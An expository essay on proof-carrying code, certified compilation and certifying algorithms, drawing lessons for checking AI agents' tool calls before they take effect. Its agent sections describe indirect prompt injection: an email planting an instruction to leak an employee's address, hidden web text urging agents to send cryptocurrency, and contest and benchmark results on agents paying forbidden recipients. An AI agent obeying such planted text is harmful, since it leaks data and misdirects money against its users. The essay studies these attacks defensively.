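# What proof-carrying code and certified compilation can teach about verifying agent actions

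## The problem: acting on the output of a producer one does not trust

Proof-carrying code is a method for safely running a program from a stranger. The stranger sends the program with a mathematical proof that the program obeys the receiving computer's published rules. The computer checks the proof and, if every step holds, runs the program. The method goes back to Necula and Lee's *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996). Two related methods, typed assembly language and certified compilation, followed over the next decade or so. All three let people rely on low-level code without having to trust the person or program that produced it.

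AI agents raise the same difficulty. An agent that pays invoices and deletes files also produces output that someone must act on or refuse. The older methods might help, but they all start from a precise mathematical account of what programs do, and a request in ordinary English has none.

In both cases, a producer that nobody vouches for supplies code or proposes an action, and a consumer has to decide whether to let it run, usually without knowing the producer's motives and with little idea of its competence. For Necula and Lee, the consumer was an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls a computer's memory and devices. The producer was an application supplying code to run inside the kernel, where one stray write can corrupt the whole machine. A digital signature would identify the sender, but a well-known sender can still ship a bug. Extra checks around every memory access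 would stop the stray write but slow the code each time it runs. Morrisett explains in *Typed Assembly Language*, a textbook chapter, that doing better is difficult because the consumer has to exclude everything bad without excluding much that is good, and has to define both formally.

### Agents, tool calls and prompt injection

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. Developers turn an LLM into an agent by connecting it to tools. The term "AI agent" has no settled definition. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses a working definition of an agent as a system that uses external tools to pursue goals for a user.

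A tool call is a request by the agent to run an outside function. The model writes the function's name and arguments, for instance `pay(supplier_account, 900)`. Ordinary software around the model then carries out the request and returns the result to the model as text. Because the model doesn't move the money itself, a consumer can check the request before it takes effect.

Agents' actions need checking because agents make mistakes, and some may serve somebody else's interests. *GoEx* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that is asked to email the user's boss but sends a sensitive message to the wrong person. In an example from *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026), a family hires a travel agency's agent, which tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission.

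Another problem is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the agent will read, so that the model does something its user never asked for. The attacker may type the instructions in directly or, in the indirect form, leave them in an email, a web page or the result of a tool call. The attack works because an LLM receives its instructions and the material it is meant to read as one stream of text, with no reliable boundary between them. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces one such email from 2025. It looks like a routine follow-up about a restructuring, but further down it contains a claim that the reader's assistant has full authorization to process employee profiles, and an instruction for the assistant to submit an employee's name and address to a "compliance validation system". In testing against ChatGPT, the attack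 worked half the time.

The security company Barracuda found phishing emails written to manipulate AI assistants as well as people (Mascellino, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, 2026). Another company, Zscaler, found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency (Mascellino, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, 2026).

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 injection attempts against 13 leading models of the time. They succeeded 8,648 times, with success rates ranging from 0.5% to 8.5% depending on the model. Contestants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which tool call to aim for, which most real attackers don't, so these rates are closer to an upper limit than to what happens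 in everyday use.

Those models are also old by now. *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) tested 14 more recent ones, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, as the payment agent of a simulated bank, using 4,371 messages that people had written to persuade such an agent to pay them. In the settings where the policy allowed some recipients and forbade others, money reached a forbidden recipient in 140 of 76,842 runs, or about one in 550. With a fixed rule check between the model and the payment tool, this happened in none of 69,297 runs. Uchibeke's company makes that check, and two of the 790 attack sessions account for half of the bad outcomes, so the exact rate deserves little weight. Still, an error rate of one in 550 would be poor for a payments department.

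Better training will presumably reduce these numbers, but Ciliberto and colleagues argue that it can only make compliance more likely, never certain. The other obvious remedies also have drawbacks. If a person has to approve every action, much of the point of delegating is lost. Withholding all passwords from the agent, as Patil and colleagues note, removes most of its usefulness along with the risk. In OpenAI's view, filters for malicious text face the same very hard problem as detecting a lie, often without the context that would help. OpenAI advises assuming that some manipulation will succeed and limiting what it can do. For a consumer, that means judging the proposed action without considering the agent's state of mind, which is how proof-based methods have always treated code.

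### What it takes to check a claim about a program

To judge output this way, a consumer first needs a specification, which is a precise statement of what a program or action should do or preserve. A specification for a sorting program could require the output to have the same entries as the input, in ascending order. A safety policy is the consumer's own specification of what a program must never do, such as writing outside its own block of memory.

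A claim about behaviour can be only as precise as the definition of that behaviour. A formal semantics is a mathematical definition of what every program or action in a language does. Morrisett gives one for a toy assembly language in five short rules. By the rule for addition, if register r1 holds 2 and register r2 holds 3, then after the instruction `r3 := r1 + r2` register r3 holds 5 and the other registers are unchanged. The rules for jumps apply only to jumps that land on a labelled place in the program, so no rule covers `jump 42`, and a machine that reaches this instruction is stuck. The informal requirement that a program should not jump to arbitrary addresses can then be stated as the mathematical claim that the machine never gets stuck.

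A proof is a derivation in a fixed logic in which a program can check every step. For example, given x ≤ 3 and y ≤ 4, the rule for adding inequalities gives x + y ≤ 7 in one step. Logs, receipts and a model's explanations of its own conduct can be useful, but they are not proofs in this sense. The term "certificate" is broader and covers any evidence, supplied with code or an action, that a program can test. The numbers 83 and 97 are a certificate that 8,051 is not prime, because multiplying them gives 8,051.

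The checker is the consumer's program that accepts or rejects a certificate. In the example just given, it would multiply the two numbers and compare the result with 8,051. A checker is sound if it never accepts a certificate for a false claim. This one is unsound because it would also accept 1 and 7 as evidence that 7 is not prime. Requiring both numbers to exceed 1 fixes the problem. However, a checker that rejects everything is sound but useless. Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* makes the same point about a compiler that fails on every input, which still counts as verified.

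The trusted computing base is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold. It includes the checker, the processor that runs the checker, and the safety policy. If the policy's author types 50,000 instead of 5,000, a flawless proof shows compliance with the wrong limit. The appeal of this approach is that the trusted computing base does not include the producer.

Two kinds of software help people find and write proofs. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver searches automatically for values that make a formula true. Given x > 3 and x < 4, with x a whole number, it reports that no such x exists. To prove a claim, one uses the solver to search for a counterexample. If none exists, the claim is true. A proof assistant is a program for writing proofs, with a small core that checks each step. The two that matter most here are Lean, which Ciliberto and colleagues use, and Rocq,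 formerly called Coq. In Lean, the whole proof of 2 + 2 = 4 can be the single word `rfl`, for reflexivity, because both sides compute to the same number.

Specifications also differ in how they can be violated. A safety property says that something bad never happens, such as an account going below zero. A liveness property says that something good eventually happens, for example that every request gets an answer. A single bad event violates a safety property permanently, so a consumer can enforce the property by refusing the step that would cause the event. No finite wait violates a liveness property, because the answer might still come later. A program that does nothing will never overdraw an account, so safety properties of this sort don't ensure that any bills get paid.

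### Three methods for trusting low-level code

With proof-carrying code (1996), the consumer publishes a safety policy and the producer supplies each program with a proof that it complies. Necula and Lee tried this on packet filters, small programs in the kernel that select which network messages reach an application. The consumer checked each proof once, in 1 to 3 milliseconds, and then ran the filter at full speed with no further checks. The proof guarantees that the code obeys the published policy, but not that the filter selects the right messages, unless the policy covers that too.

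In typed assembly language, type annotations state what kind of value each register must hold at a given point in the code. *From System F to Typed Assembly Language* (Morrisett, Walker and colleagues, 1998) showed how a compiler can carry types from a high-level program down to assembly code. Code that passes the type check cannot break the language's abstractions, for example by treating an ordinary number as the address of a piece of code. This guarantee is modest, because code that passes can still return the wrong result. *TALx86* (Morrisett, Crary and colleagues), which describes a version for Intel processors, includes a sample function that adds up the first n numbers. The function would still pass the check without the instruction that puts the sum where the caller expects it.

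Certified compilation (from the 2000s) concerns the compiler, the program that translates source code into machine code. A compiler bug can silently turn a correct program into an incorrect one. CompCert, a compiler for nearly all of the C language, comes with a machine-checked proof that the code it generates behaves as the source program prescribes. The first public release came in 2008, and in March 2026, according to the CompCert project's site, the compiler was qualified for use with an avionics computer on ATR 42/72 aircraft. CompCert guarantees that the translation is faithful, so if the source program pays the wrong person, the compiled program will too.

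### The office assistant

In a hypothetical example, an LLM agent works as an office assistant with access to a firm's mailbox, bank account and shared folder. It receives this instruction: "Pay this month's supplier invoices, at most 5,000 euros in all, and clear out the old drafts in the shared folder." Four invoices are waiting, for 1,800, 1,450, 900 and 815 euros. Each payment may carry a fee of up to 10 euros. One email contains a planted instruction to send payment to a different account.

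The assistant is the producer, and its output is its tool calls, such as outgoing bank payments or deletions in a shared folder. The consumer is the firm or, in practice, the software the firm places between the assistant and its tools.

Part of the instruction turns into mathematics at once. Write *spent* for the number of euros that have left the account under this instruction. "At most 5,000 euros in all" then becomes

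*spent* ≤ 5,000, at every moment.

This is a safety property that a program can evaluate. Ciliberto and colleagues write the budget clause of their travel contract the same way, with a limit of 2,000 euros. People will agree on whether 4,200 satisfies the formula even if they disagree about the rest of the instruction.

"Old drafts" is harder to define. A file might count as old after a month without changes, after a year, or as soon as a final version exists. A draft might be any file with "draft" in its name, but that rule would include a signed contract that was never renamed and miss a half-finished budget saved as "notes2". Even "clear out" could mean deleting the files or moving them to an archive. Each reading is easy enough to write as a formula, but the instruction does not specify which one is meant, and the person who typed it may never have decided. Patil and colleagues count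 this kind of ambiguity among the common flaws of stating intent in natural language. A proof cannot resolve it, because a proof about the wrong set of files would also pass the checker.

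## How proof-carrying code works

A consumer can't ask for a proof about "old drafts" until somebody has said exactly which files those are. Necula and Lee therefore begin with the consumer, which publishes a safety policy before any program arrives. The policy has three parts:

- a verification-condition generator, which is a procedure that reads a program and computes a logical formula (the verification condition) whose truth implies that the program is safe;
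- proof rules, which fix the steps of reasoning that a proof of this formula may use;
- a precondition, which states what the consumer guarantees about memory and registers at the moment it starts the program.

The producer runs the generator on its program, proves the resulting formula, and sends the program and the proof together. The consumer then runs the generator again on the code it received and checks that the proof proves exactly that formula. The consumer must compute the formula itself, because otherwise a producer could send any program along with the formula 1 = 1 and a correct proof of it.

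### A machine that gets stuck before it does harm

Necula and Lee wrote their programs for the DEC Alpha, a 64-bit processor of the 1990s. Their simplified version of its language has eleven registers, r0 to r10, each holding a whole number from 0 to 2⁶⁴ − 1. Results outside this range wrap around, so the formulas use ⊕ and ⊖ for addition and subtraction modulo 2⁶⁴. The letter m stands for the contents of memory. The expression sel(m, a) is the word at address a, and upd(m, a, v) is the memory that results from writing v at address a.

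The definition of safety uses an abstract machine, an idealised Alpha processor that checks every memory access first. A read from address a requires rd(a), meaning that a is safe to read, and a write requires wr(a). If a check fails, the machine is stuck, like Morrisett's toy machine at `jump 42`. A program is safe if this never happens. The real Alpha has no such checks and would perform the unsafe access, so the proof has to show that every check would succeed. The program then runs the same way without the checks.

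This machine has no pipeline, cache, timing or interrupts. Necula and Lee argue that a complete description of the processor would be extremely complex and probably hard to trust. The guarantee therefore covers only what this simplified machine includes, so a program that leaked a secret through its running time could pass.

### From a program to a formula

The generator starts at the end of the program and works backwards, using a method Robert Floyd published in 1967. For each instruction, it computes a condition that must hold just before the instruction runs for that instruction and everything after it to be safe. In the table, C is the condition already computed for the next line, s and d are registers, and n is a constant.

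| Instruction | What the abstract machine does | Condition before the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| `ADDQ s, n, d` (add) | puts s ⊕ n in d | C, with s ⊕ n in place of d |
| `LDQ d, n(s)` (load) | if rd(s ⊕ n), copies the word at s ⊕ n into d | rd(s ⊕ n) ∧ C, with sel(m, s ⊕ n) in place of d in C |
| `STQ s, n(d)` (store) | if wr(d ⊕ n), writes s at address d ⊕ n | wr(d ⊕ n) ∧ C, with upd(m, d ⊕ n, s) in place of m in C |
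| `BEQ s, L` (branch) | jumps to L if s = 0, otherwise goes on | (s = 0 ⇒ the condition at L) ∧ (s ≠ 0 ⇒ C) |
| `RET` (return) | stops | the postcondition |

Most of the calculation consists of substitutions. After `ADDQ r0, 8, r1`, register r1 holds r0 ⊕ 8, so if the rest of the program requires wr(r1), the condition before the addition is wr(r0 ⊕ 8). Each load or store also adds its own requirement, and a branch requires safety along whichever path the program takes. The policy can also include a postcondition, which specifies what must be true when the program returns.

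For a program Π with precondition Pre and postcondition Post, the complete formula is

SP(Π, Pre, Post) = ∀r0 … ∀r10 ∀m. Pre ⇒ VC₁

where VC₁ is the condition before the first instruction. In words, whatever the registers and memory contain, if the precondition holds then so does VC₁. Necula and Lee call this formula the safety predicate.

### The resource-access program

Their worked example is a kernel that keeps a table with one entry per user process. Each entry consists of two neighbouring eight-byte words, a tag and a data word. A process may install code in the kernel to work on its own entry. It may read both words, but it may write the data word only if the tag is not zero, and it may never write the tag. The kernel starts the code with the address of the right entry in r0. As a precondition, this becomes four statements joined by "and":

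- r0 mod 2⁶⁴ = r0 (r0 holds a valid register value)
- rd(r0) (the tag is readable)
- rd(r0 ⊕ 8) (the data word is readable)
- sel(m, r0) ≠ 0 ⇒ wr(r0 ⊕ 8) (if the tag is not zero, the data word is writable)

The policy doesn't grant access to any other address, so a program that might touch one can't be proved safe. In this way, the policy forbids by default whatever it doesn't mention. The kernel also relies on certain other registers staying unchanged, which needs no proof because the simplified language has no names for those registers.

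The program adds 1 to the data word if it is writable:

```
1    ADDQ  r0, 8, r1     ; r1 := address of the data word
2    LDQ   r0, 8(r0)     ; r0 := data word
3    LDQ   r2, -8(r1)    ; r2 := tag
4    ADDQ  r0, 1, r0     ; r0 := data word + 1
5    BEQ   r2, L1        ; if the tag is 0, skip the store
6    STQ   r0, 0(r1)     ; write the new value
L1   RET
```

Necula and Lee deliberately made the program slightly awkward. Line 2 overwrites r0, the only register that the precondition describes, and line 3 reaches the tag indirectly, through r1. Lines 2 and 4 prepare the new value before the program has checked whether it may write it, because that order suits the processor's pipeline. They wanted to show that such optimisations don't interfere with a proof.

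The postcondition is *true*, which demands nothing. Working upwards from there, and dropping parts that are trivially true, the generator's rules give:

| Before line | Condition |
|---|---|
| L1 | true |
| 6 | wr(r1) |
| 5 | r2 ≠ 0 ⇒ wr(r1) |
| 4 | r2 ≠ 0 ⇒ wr(r1) |
| 3 | rd(r1 ⊖ 8) ∧ (sel(m, r1 ⊖ 8) ≠ 0 ⇒ wr(r1)) |
| 2 | rd(r0 ⊕ 8) ∧ rd(r1 ⊖ 8) ∧ (sel(m, r1 ⊖ 8) ≠ 0 ⇒ wr(r1)) |
| 1 | rd(r0 ⊕ 8) ∧ rd(r0 ⊕ 8 ⊖ 8) ∧ (sel(m, r0 ⊕ 8 ⊖ 8) ≠ 0 ⇒ wr(r0 ⊕ 8)) |

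Line 4 changes r0, but r0 doesn't occur in the condition below it, so the condition stays the same. Line 1 replaces every r1 with r0 ⊕ 8, which leaves only r0 and memory in the condition, as in the precondition.

It remains to prove that the precondition implies the last row, which has three conjuncts.

The conjunct rd(r0 ⊕ 8) is already part of the precondition.

For rd(r0 ⊕ 8 ⊖ 8), the precondition gives rd(r0), so the proof needs r0 ⊕ 8 ⊖ 8 = r0. This equality would always hold in ordinary arithmetic, but with wrap-around it can fail for a number too large for a register. For example, starting from 2⁶⁴, adding 8 gives 8, and subtracting 8 then gives 0. The proof rule therefore permits this step only for a number e with e mod 2⁶⁴ = e, which is why the precondition includes its odd-looking first statement.

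To prove the implication, we assume that sel(m, r0 ⊕ 8 ⊖ 8) is not zero. By the same equation, sel(m, r0) is not zero, so the last statement of the precondition gives wr(r0 ⊕ 8).

A simple theorem prover, a program that searches for proofs, found this proof without help. The code, its proof and a table of the rules the proof uses fit into 340 bytes, and checking the proof took 1.4 milliseconds.

### Why tampering does no harm

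The checker is small, about five pages of C code. Necula and Lee write proofs in the Edinburgh Logical Framework, a typed language for describing logics. Each claim corresponds to a type, and a proof of the claim is an expression of that type, so checking a proof means type-checking that expression. The same checker works for any policy expressed in this form.

Suppose an attacker intercepts the resource-access program and deletes line 5, so that the store always happens. The consumer's generator now computes a different formula, which requires wr(r0 ⊕ 8) unconditionally. The old proof doesn't prove this formula, so the checker rejects the package. The attacker can't write a new proof either, because the formula is false: the precondition allows a tag of zero with a read-only data word. If the attacker alters only the proof, the checker rejects it unless it still proves the original formula,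 in which case the code is as safe as before.

A subtler attacker might change line 4 to add 100 instead of 1. Because r0 doesn't occur in the condition at that point, the generator computes the same formula as before. The old proof passes, and the kernel runs a program that puts the wrong number in the table. The policy permits this because it restricts when the program may write the data word, but not what it may write. Necula and Lee call their packages tamper-proof, meaning that any change the checker misses leaves a program that still obeys the policy. That guarantee doesn't protect the process whose number should have gone up by 1, though a digital signature on the code would catch the change.

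### The safety theorem

The scheme rests on a theorem. Suppose that SP(Π, Pre, Post) has a proof under the policy's rules, and that the abstract machine starts Π in a state that satisfies Pre. Then every state the machine reaches is of one of two kinds:

- it is a final state, at a `RET`, and satisfies Post; or
- the machine can take another step.

The machine therefore never gets stuck, which means no rd or wr check ever fails. The real processor, which doesn't perform the checks, behaves the same way.

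Necula and Lee leave the proof to a technical report, but Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), proves the theorem for a closely related generator. The main lemma concerns a single step. If the current state satisfies the condition for the current instruction, then the machine can execute that instruction, and the new state satisfies the condition for the next one. For a load, the condition includes rd(s ⊕ n), so the check succeeds. The rest of the condition is C with the loaded value in place of d, so C holds once d contains that value. The argument for the other instructions is similar. Since the precondition guarantees the condition before line 1, applying the lemma repeatedly covers a run of any length.

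Two of the theorem's assumptions are the consumer's responsibility. The kernel must start the program in a state that satisfies the precondition. If a bug puts the address of another process's entry in r0, a valid proof won't prevent the program from changing that entry. The proof rules must also be correct for the machine, since a false rule about arithmetic could allow a proof that an unsafe program is safe.

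### The packet filters

To test the idea on something useful, Necula and Lee wrote four packet filters by hand in Alpha assembly language. Each filter returns its result for a packet in register r0.

The policy allows a filter to read the packet and a 16-byte scratch area, and to write only to the scratch area. All branches must go forward, which also guarantees that a filter finishes, because it can execute each instruction at most once. In the precondition, r1 holds the packet's address, r2 its length and r3 the address of the scratch area. The statement that allows reading the packet is

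∀i. (0 ≤ i < r2 ∧ i is a multiple of 8) ⇒ rd(r1 ⊕ i).

The precondition also guarantees that r2 is at least 64, the minimum length of an Ethernet packet. A filter can load the word at offset 8 without testing the length first, because 8 < 64 ≤ r2. But the filter for TCP packets finds the port number at an offset that depends on a byte in the packet and can be as large as 76. A packet might be shorter than that, so the filter has to compare the offset with r2 before reading, or no proof will exist.

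| Filter | Packets it should accept | Instructions | Size with proof (bytes) | Checking time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all IP packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| 2 | IP packets from a given network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| 3 | IP or ARP packets between two given networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| 4 | TCP packets for a given port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

The proofs were about three times the size of the code. Checking a proof never took more than 25 kilobytes of heap memory. Producing one took 5 to 10 seconds, thousands of times longer than checking it. The prover, which its makers call a toy, sometimes needed help with arithmetic.

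Necula and Lee then measured the filters' speed on a 175-megahertz Alpha, using 200,000 packets recorded from a busy network at Carnegie Mellon University. They compared the results with those from three other methods of making filters safe to run.

At the time, packet filters usually ran in the BSD Packet Filter, a kernel interpreter that executes filters written in a restricted language and checks each memory access as it happens. The filters with proofs ran about ten times faster.

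Software fault isolation inserts extra instructions that check or confine each memory access. The filters with proofs were about 25% faster than the fault-isolated ones. This is the cleanest of the comparisons because both sides used the same hand-written code and differed only in the inserted checks. The fault-isolated filters also followed a looser rule, which let them read a whole 2,048-byte block around the packet even when the packet was shorter.

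The remaining alternative was Modula-3, a programming language whose type system rules out stray memory accesses. According to Necula, the filters with proofs were twice as fast as those in Modula-3. Part of that gap is presumably because the filters with proofs were hand-tuned assembly, while the Modula-3 filters were compiled. But the compiler also inserted bounds checks that were unnecessary because every packet has at least 64 bytes. Programmers could not express that minimum in Modula-3's types, but they can state it in a precondition.

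The proof is checked only once, and faster execution makes up for the checking time after enough packets. Filter 4 reached that point after 1,200 packets compared with the interpreter, 10,500 compared with Modula-3 and 28,000 compared with fault isolation. The network carried about 1,000 packets a second, so even the longest of these periods was under half a minute. However, 1.71 milliseconds of checking time spread over 28,000 packets is a gain of only about 0.06 microseconds per packet. Speed therefore justifies a proof only if the same code runs many times. An agent's payment happens once, so a proof for it would have to be worth having for reasons other than speed.

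The proofs don't show that a filter selects the right packets, because the postcondition for all four filters is *true*, as in the resource-access example. A "filter" that consists of a single `RET` has a trivial proof and returns whatever value happened to be in r0. A version of Filter 4 with the wrong port number also has a proof. In principle, a postcondition for Filter 1 could require r0 to be non-zero exactly when the packet's type field contains the code for IP, and a proof would then show that the filter selects the right packets. But the kernel's designer would have to find out what each application needs and write a different postcondition for it.

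The designer has little reason to go to that trouble, because a filter that picks the wrong packets mostly harms the application that supplied it. By contrast, the firm with the office assistant is both the consumer and the one that loses money if the assistant makes a permitted payment to the wrong supplier.

### Other policies, and programs with loops

Appel and Felten (2001) call the early system's memory-safety policy simple and show how to specify many others. Necula and Lee already sketch a richer version of their table, in which the tag becomes a lock. The program must acquire the lock before it writes the data word, and a postcondition requires it to release the lock before it returns.

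In a later textbook chapter, also titled *Proof-Carrying Code*, Necula describes a system in which the consumer can change the policy without changing most of the generator and the checker. The policy includes the vocabulary of the formulas, the proof rules, and the preconditions and postconditions of functions. One version of the system enforces Java's typing rules with about 150 proof rules. The policy can also attach a precondition to each function the consumer exposes to the untrusted program, and the program then needs a proof that the precondition holds at every call. For a payment function, the precondition could be that the amount does not exceed the remaining budget.

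In the 1997 paper, Necula applies the method to ML, a high-level language with a strict type system. Programmers sometimes want to add an assembly-language function to an ML program, and a mistake in that function can corrupt data that the ML code relies on. Necula replaces rd(a) with rules about types. Under one of these rules, a list is either 0, for the empty list, or the address of two readable words, the first holding an element and the second another list. The function must therefore have a branch that excludes 0 before it reads from a list, or the proof that the read is allowed will not go through, much as the resource-access program had to test the tag before writing.

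The example function adds up the numbers in a list, so it contains a loop. Loops are a problem for a generator that works backwards, because the condition at the top of the loop depends on the condition at the bottom. The program jumps back to the top from there, so the condition at the top depends on itself. To avoid this circularity, the producer supplies a loop invariant, a statement that is true every time execution reaches the top of the loop. In Necula's example, the invariant is that one register holds a list of the right type and another, which keeps the running total, holds an integer.

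The generator uses the invariant as the condition at the top of the loop. It also adds to the formula a separate demand that the invariant imply the condition of the instruction after it. If Inv is the set of places that have invariants, including the start of the program, where the invariant is the precondition, the complete formula becomes

∀ registers and memory. ⋀ (Iᵢ ⇒ VCᵢ₊₁), for every i in Inv.

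For the summing function, the proof must show that the invariant holds when execution first reaches the loop. It does, because the argument is a list and the total starts at 0, which is an integer. The proof must also show that each pass preserves the invariant and makes only safe memory accesses, and that the total is an integer when the list runs out, as the postcondition requires. The postcondition does not require the sum to be correct, so a function that returned 0 for every list would also satisfy it.

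The consumer doesn't have to trust the invariant, because a bad one can only leave the producer without a valid proof. If the invariant is false, the proof will fail either at the entrance to the loop or after some pass through it. If it is true but too weak, it won't be enough to prove that the memory accesses are safe.

In 1996, Necula and Lee tried a loop in a 39-instruction routine that computes the checksum of an IP header. The package was 1,610 bytes, the proof took 3.6 milliseconds to check, and the routine ran twice as fast as the standard C version in the kernel. However, they had to write the loop's invariant by hand. For type safety, simple rules are often enough to find an invariant, since it usually just lists the types of the registers in use. For assembly programs in general, Necula and Lee regard finding invariants as the main obstacle to generating proofs automatically.

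## Finding a proof and checking one

In proof-carrying code, the consumer only has to check the proof, which is the easier job. The producer has to write the invariants and find the proof, and the approach works only if producers can do both.

Finding a proof can be arbitrarily hard. In a logic rich enough to express addition and multiplication of whole numbers, no program can always tell whether a formula has a proof. A producer that tries every possible proof in order of length will eventually find one if one exists. If none exists, the search never ends, and the producer may never learn that there is no proof.

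Checking a proof is mechanical compared with finding one, and the time it takes grows with the proof's length. A formula can be provable and still have no proof short enough to send. Proof length was not a problem for the packet filters of 1996, but the longest filter had only 47 instructions.

### A compiler that proves its output safe

A certifying compiler produces machine code together with a proof that the code is safe. Necula and Lee (1998) present one named Touchstone in *The Design and Implementation of a Certifying Compiler*. It compiles a type-safe subset of C for the Alpha processor. In this subset, every array access includes a test that the index is within bounds. These tests slow a program down, so Touchstone removes those it can show will always succeed.

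One of their examples adds up the elements of an array a:

```
for (i = 0; i < length(a); i++)
    s += a[i];
```

Reading a[i] is safe if 0 ≤ i < length(a). The loop's own test gives the second inequality. For the first, the compiler detects that i starts at 0 and only ever increases, so it adds i ≥ 0 to the loop invariant. Each integer takes up four bytes, so the part of the verification condition that concerns the read is

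(a is an array of integers ∧ i ≥ 0 ∧ i < length(a)) ⇒ rd(a + 4i).

One proof rule, which permits reading an array at any index within its bounds, is enough to prove this.

The compiler supplies the invariants, which had been the main obstacle for hand-written code. It also makes the proof easy to find. Touchstone removes a bounds check only after establishing that the index is valid, so the theorem prover only has to handle the same arithmetic as the compiler. If the compiler can't establish this, it leaves the check in the program, which makes the code slower but ensures that it can still be proved safe.

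Necula and Lee tried Touchstone on eight programs, including image filters, a sorting routine and a decompression routine. The compiled code ran about 10% faster on average than the GNU compiler's output and about 12% slower than the manufacturer's own compiler's output, although neither of those outputs included bounds tests. Three of the programs needed a one-line precondition from the programmer. In two others, some bounds tests had to stay because the indices depended on the contents of other tables.

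The proofs averaged 2.5 times the size of the code. Compiling took 72% of the total time, finding the proofs took 22%, and the consumer's work of generating the verification conditions and checking the proofs took 6%. Finding a proof therefore took about four times as long as the consumer's work, compared with thousands of times as long for the packet filters.

These proofs cover only type and memory safety. During development, one compiler bug went undetected because the incorrect output was still type-safe. The method also requires a producer that derives its code from a source program in a safe language, since that derivation contains most of the argument for safety. A language model that proposes `pay(supplier_account, 900)` has no such derivation, so the proof has to come from somewhere else.

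### Shrinking the proof

Ordinary compression halved the size of Touchstone's proofs. Necula and Rahul found a much better method in *Oracle-Based Checking of Untrusted Software* (2001). Their checker reconstructs the proof from the policy's rules, and the producer sends a string of bits, known as an oracle, that picks the right rule wherever more than one fits. Picking one of four rules takes two bits, and a step where only one rule fits, as with the array rule above, takes none.

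The consumer doesn't have to trust the oracle, because no bit can make the checker apply a rule that doesn't fit. A wrong bit can lead the checker to a dead end, and then it rejects the program. For the type safety of programs compiled from Java, the oracles averaged 12% of the size of the code, about a thirtieth the size of earlier proofs. The reduction is greatest for routine properties like this one, where the checker rarely has to make a choice.

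### Certificates for other kinds of answers

Programs that compute ordinary answers can supply certificates too. McConnell, Mehlhorn, Näher and Schweitzer survey such programs in *Certifying Algorithms* (2011). A certifying algorithm returns each answer with evidence that a much simpler program can check.

Suppose a hotel has to divide guests between two dining rooms so that no two guests who have quarrelled share a room. If a division exists, the algorithm returns a list of who goes where, and the checker confirms that every quarrel is between guests in different rooms. If no division exists, the algorithm returns a ring with an odd number of guests, each of whom has quarrelled with the next. Three guests who have all quarrelled with one another form such a ring. The guests around the ring would have to alternate between rooms, and after an odd number of steps the first guest would have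 to be in both. Every impossible case contains such a ring, so both answers have a short certificate.

Some questions seem to have a short certificate for only one answer. If a courier can visit 200 given towns and return home within 3,000 kilometres, the route is the certificate. If no such route exists, no known form of certificate is guaranteed to be short. A consumer can therefore quickly check an agent's claim that a travel plan costs less than 3,000 euros, but may have no practical way to check the claim that no cheaper plan exists.

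### Two decades without a cheap source of proofs

Full proof-carrying code saw little use in the two decades after these papers, mainly because producers had no easy way to generate proofs. Certifying compilers could generate them for type safety, but Java's built-in verifier already checked that property without a separate proof. Proving anything more ambitious required experts. The seL4 microkernel, a small operating-system kernel, took about two person-years to build and twenty to verify, according to *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026). The author of a packet filter was unlikely to take on that kind of work, especially when most of the benefit went to the owner of the kernel that ran the filter.

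Formal verification in general had similar problems. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* lists missing tools, the cost of using existing ones, and the risk that nobody adopts the verified code. For the successors of the old packet filters, the Linux kernel instead analyses each program itself and requires no proof from the producer. The original idea has returned to this setting only recently, with projects such as *Keel* (2026), a proof checker that runs inside the Linux kernel.

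### Language models as provers

A checker treats a proof the same way no matter who wrote it, so a language model can write the proof in place of an expert without anyone trusting the model. Kamran, Devanbu and Stanford (2024) proposed in *Vision Paper* that a model should supply a safety proof with the code it writes. As in Necula's later system, every function that could do damage had a precondition, and the model had to prove that the precondition held at each call.

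In a test by Kamran and colleagues, GPT-4 had to write a function that joins a fixed folder path to a file name supplied from outside. A name such as `../../etc/passwd` is dangerous because it leads out of the folder. GPT-4 succeeded on its first attempt, which used about 3,350 tokens (the fragments of text by which providers bill) and cost 11 cents. However, the function had its own precondition ruling out dangerous names, so the caller still had to prove that the name was harmless. Kamran and colleagues also made sure that the preconditions didn't contradict each other, because contradictory preconditions would make the proof trivial and the function impossible to call.

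By 2026, models could handle far larger proofs. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports a proof about all of xv6, a small teaching kernel, down to the bytes of the compiled program. The work took 102 days, starting from just an idea, and uncovered 11 bugs in the kernel. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, helped write the proofs, and the researchers didn't have to read them because Rocq checked them. But the researchers had to lay out the overall plan in detail, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as the paper.

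### Proofs for 123 libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem reported proofs for many programs at once. They started from fuzzing, which means running software on huge numbers of random inputs to try to make it crash. Google's OSS-Fuzz project does this for open-source libraries, using short programs called harnesses that pass the random bytes to a library's functions. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude turned such tests into proofs. As Lim and colleagues explain, the procedure for each harness was as follows:

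1. A compiler combines the library and the harness into one program for RISC-V, a processor design with a fairly simple instruction set. It also inserts tests that turn silent memory errors into crashes.
2. Software generates the statement to prove from this program and a formal semantics of RISC-V and Linux processes. Nobody writes any part of the statement by hand.
3. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's core checks it.
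4. If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library, and the software generates a new statement for the patched program.

The statement is that the program ends normally, with no memory error or failed assertion, for every input smaller than 64 MB, every response of the modelled operating system and every memory layout. Because it requires the program to end, the statement includes a liveness property as well as memory safety. Anthropic could raise the 64 MB limit, but Claude would then have to redo the proof.

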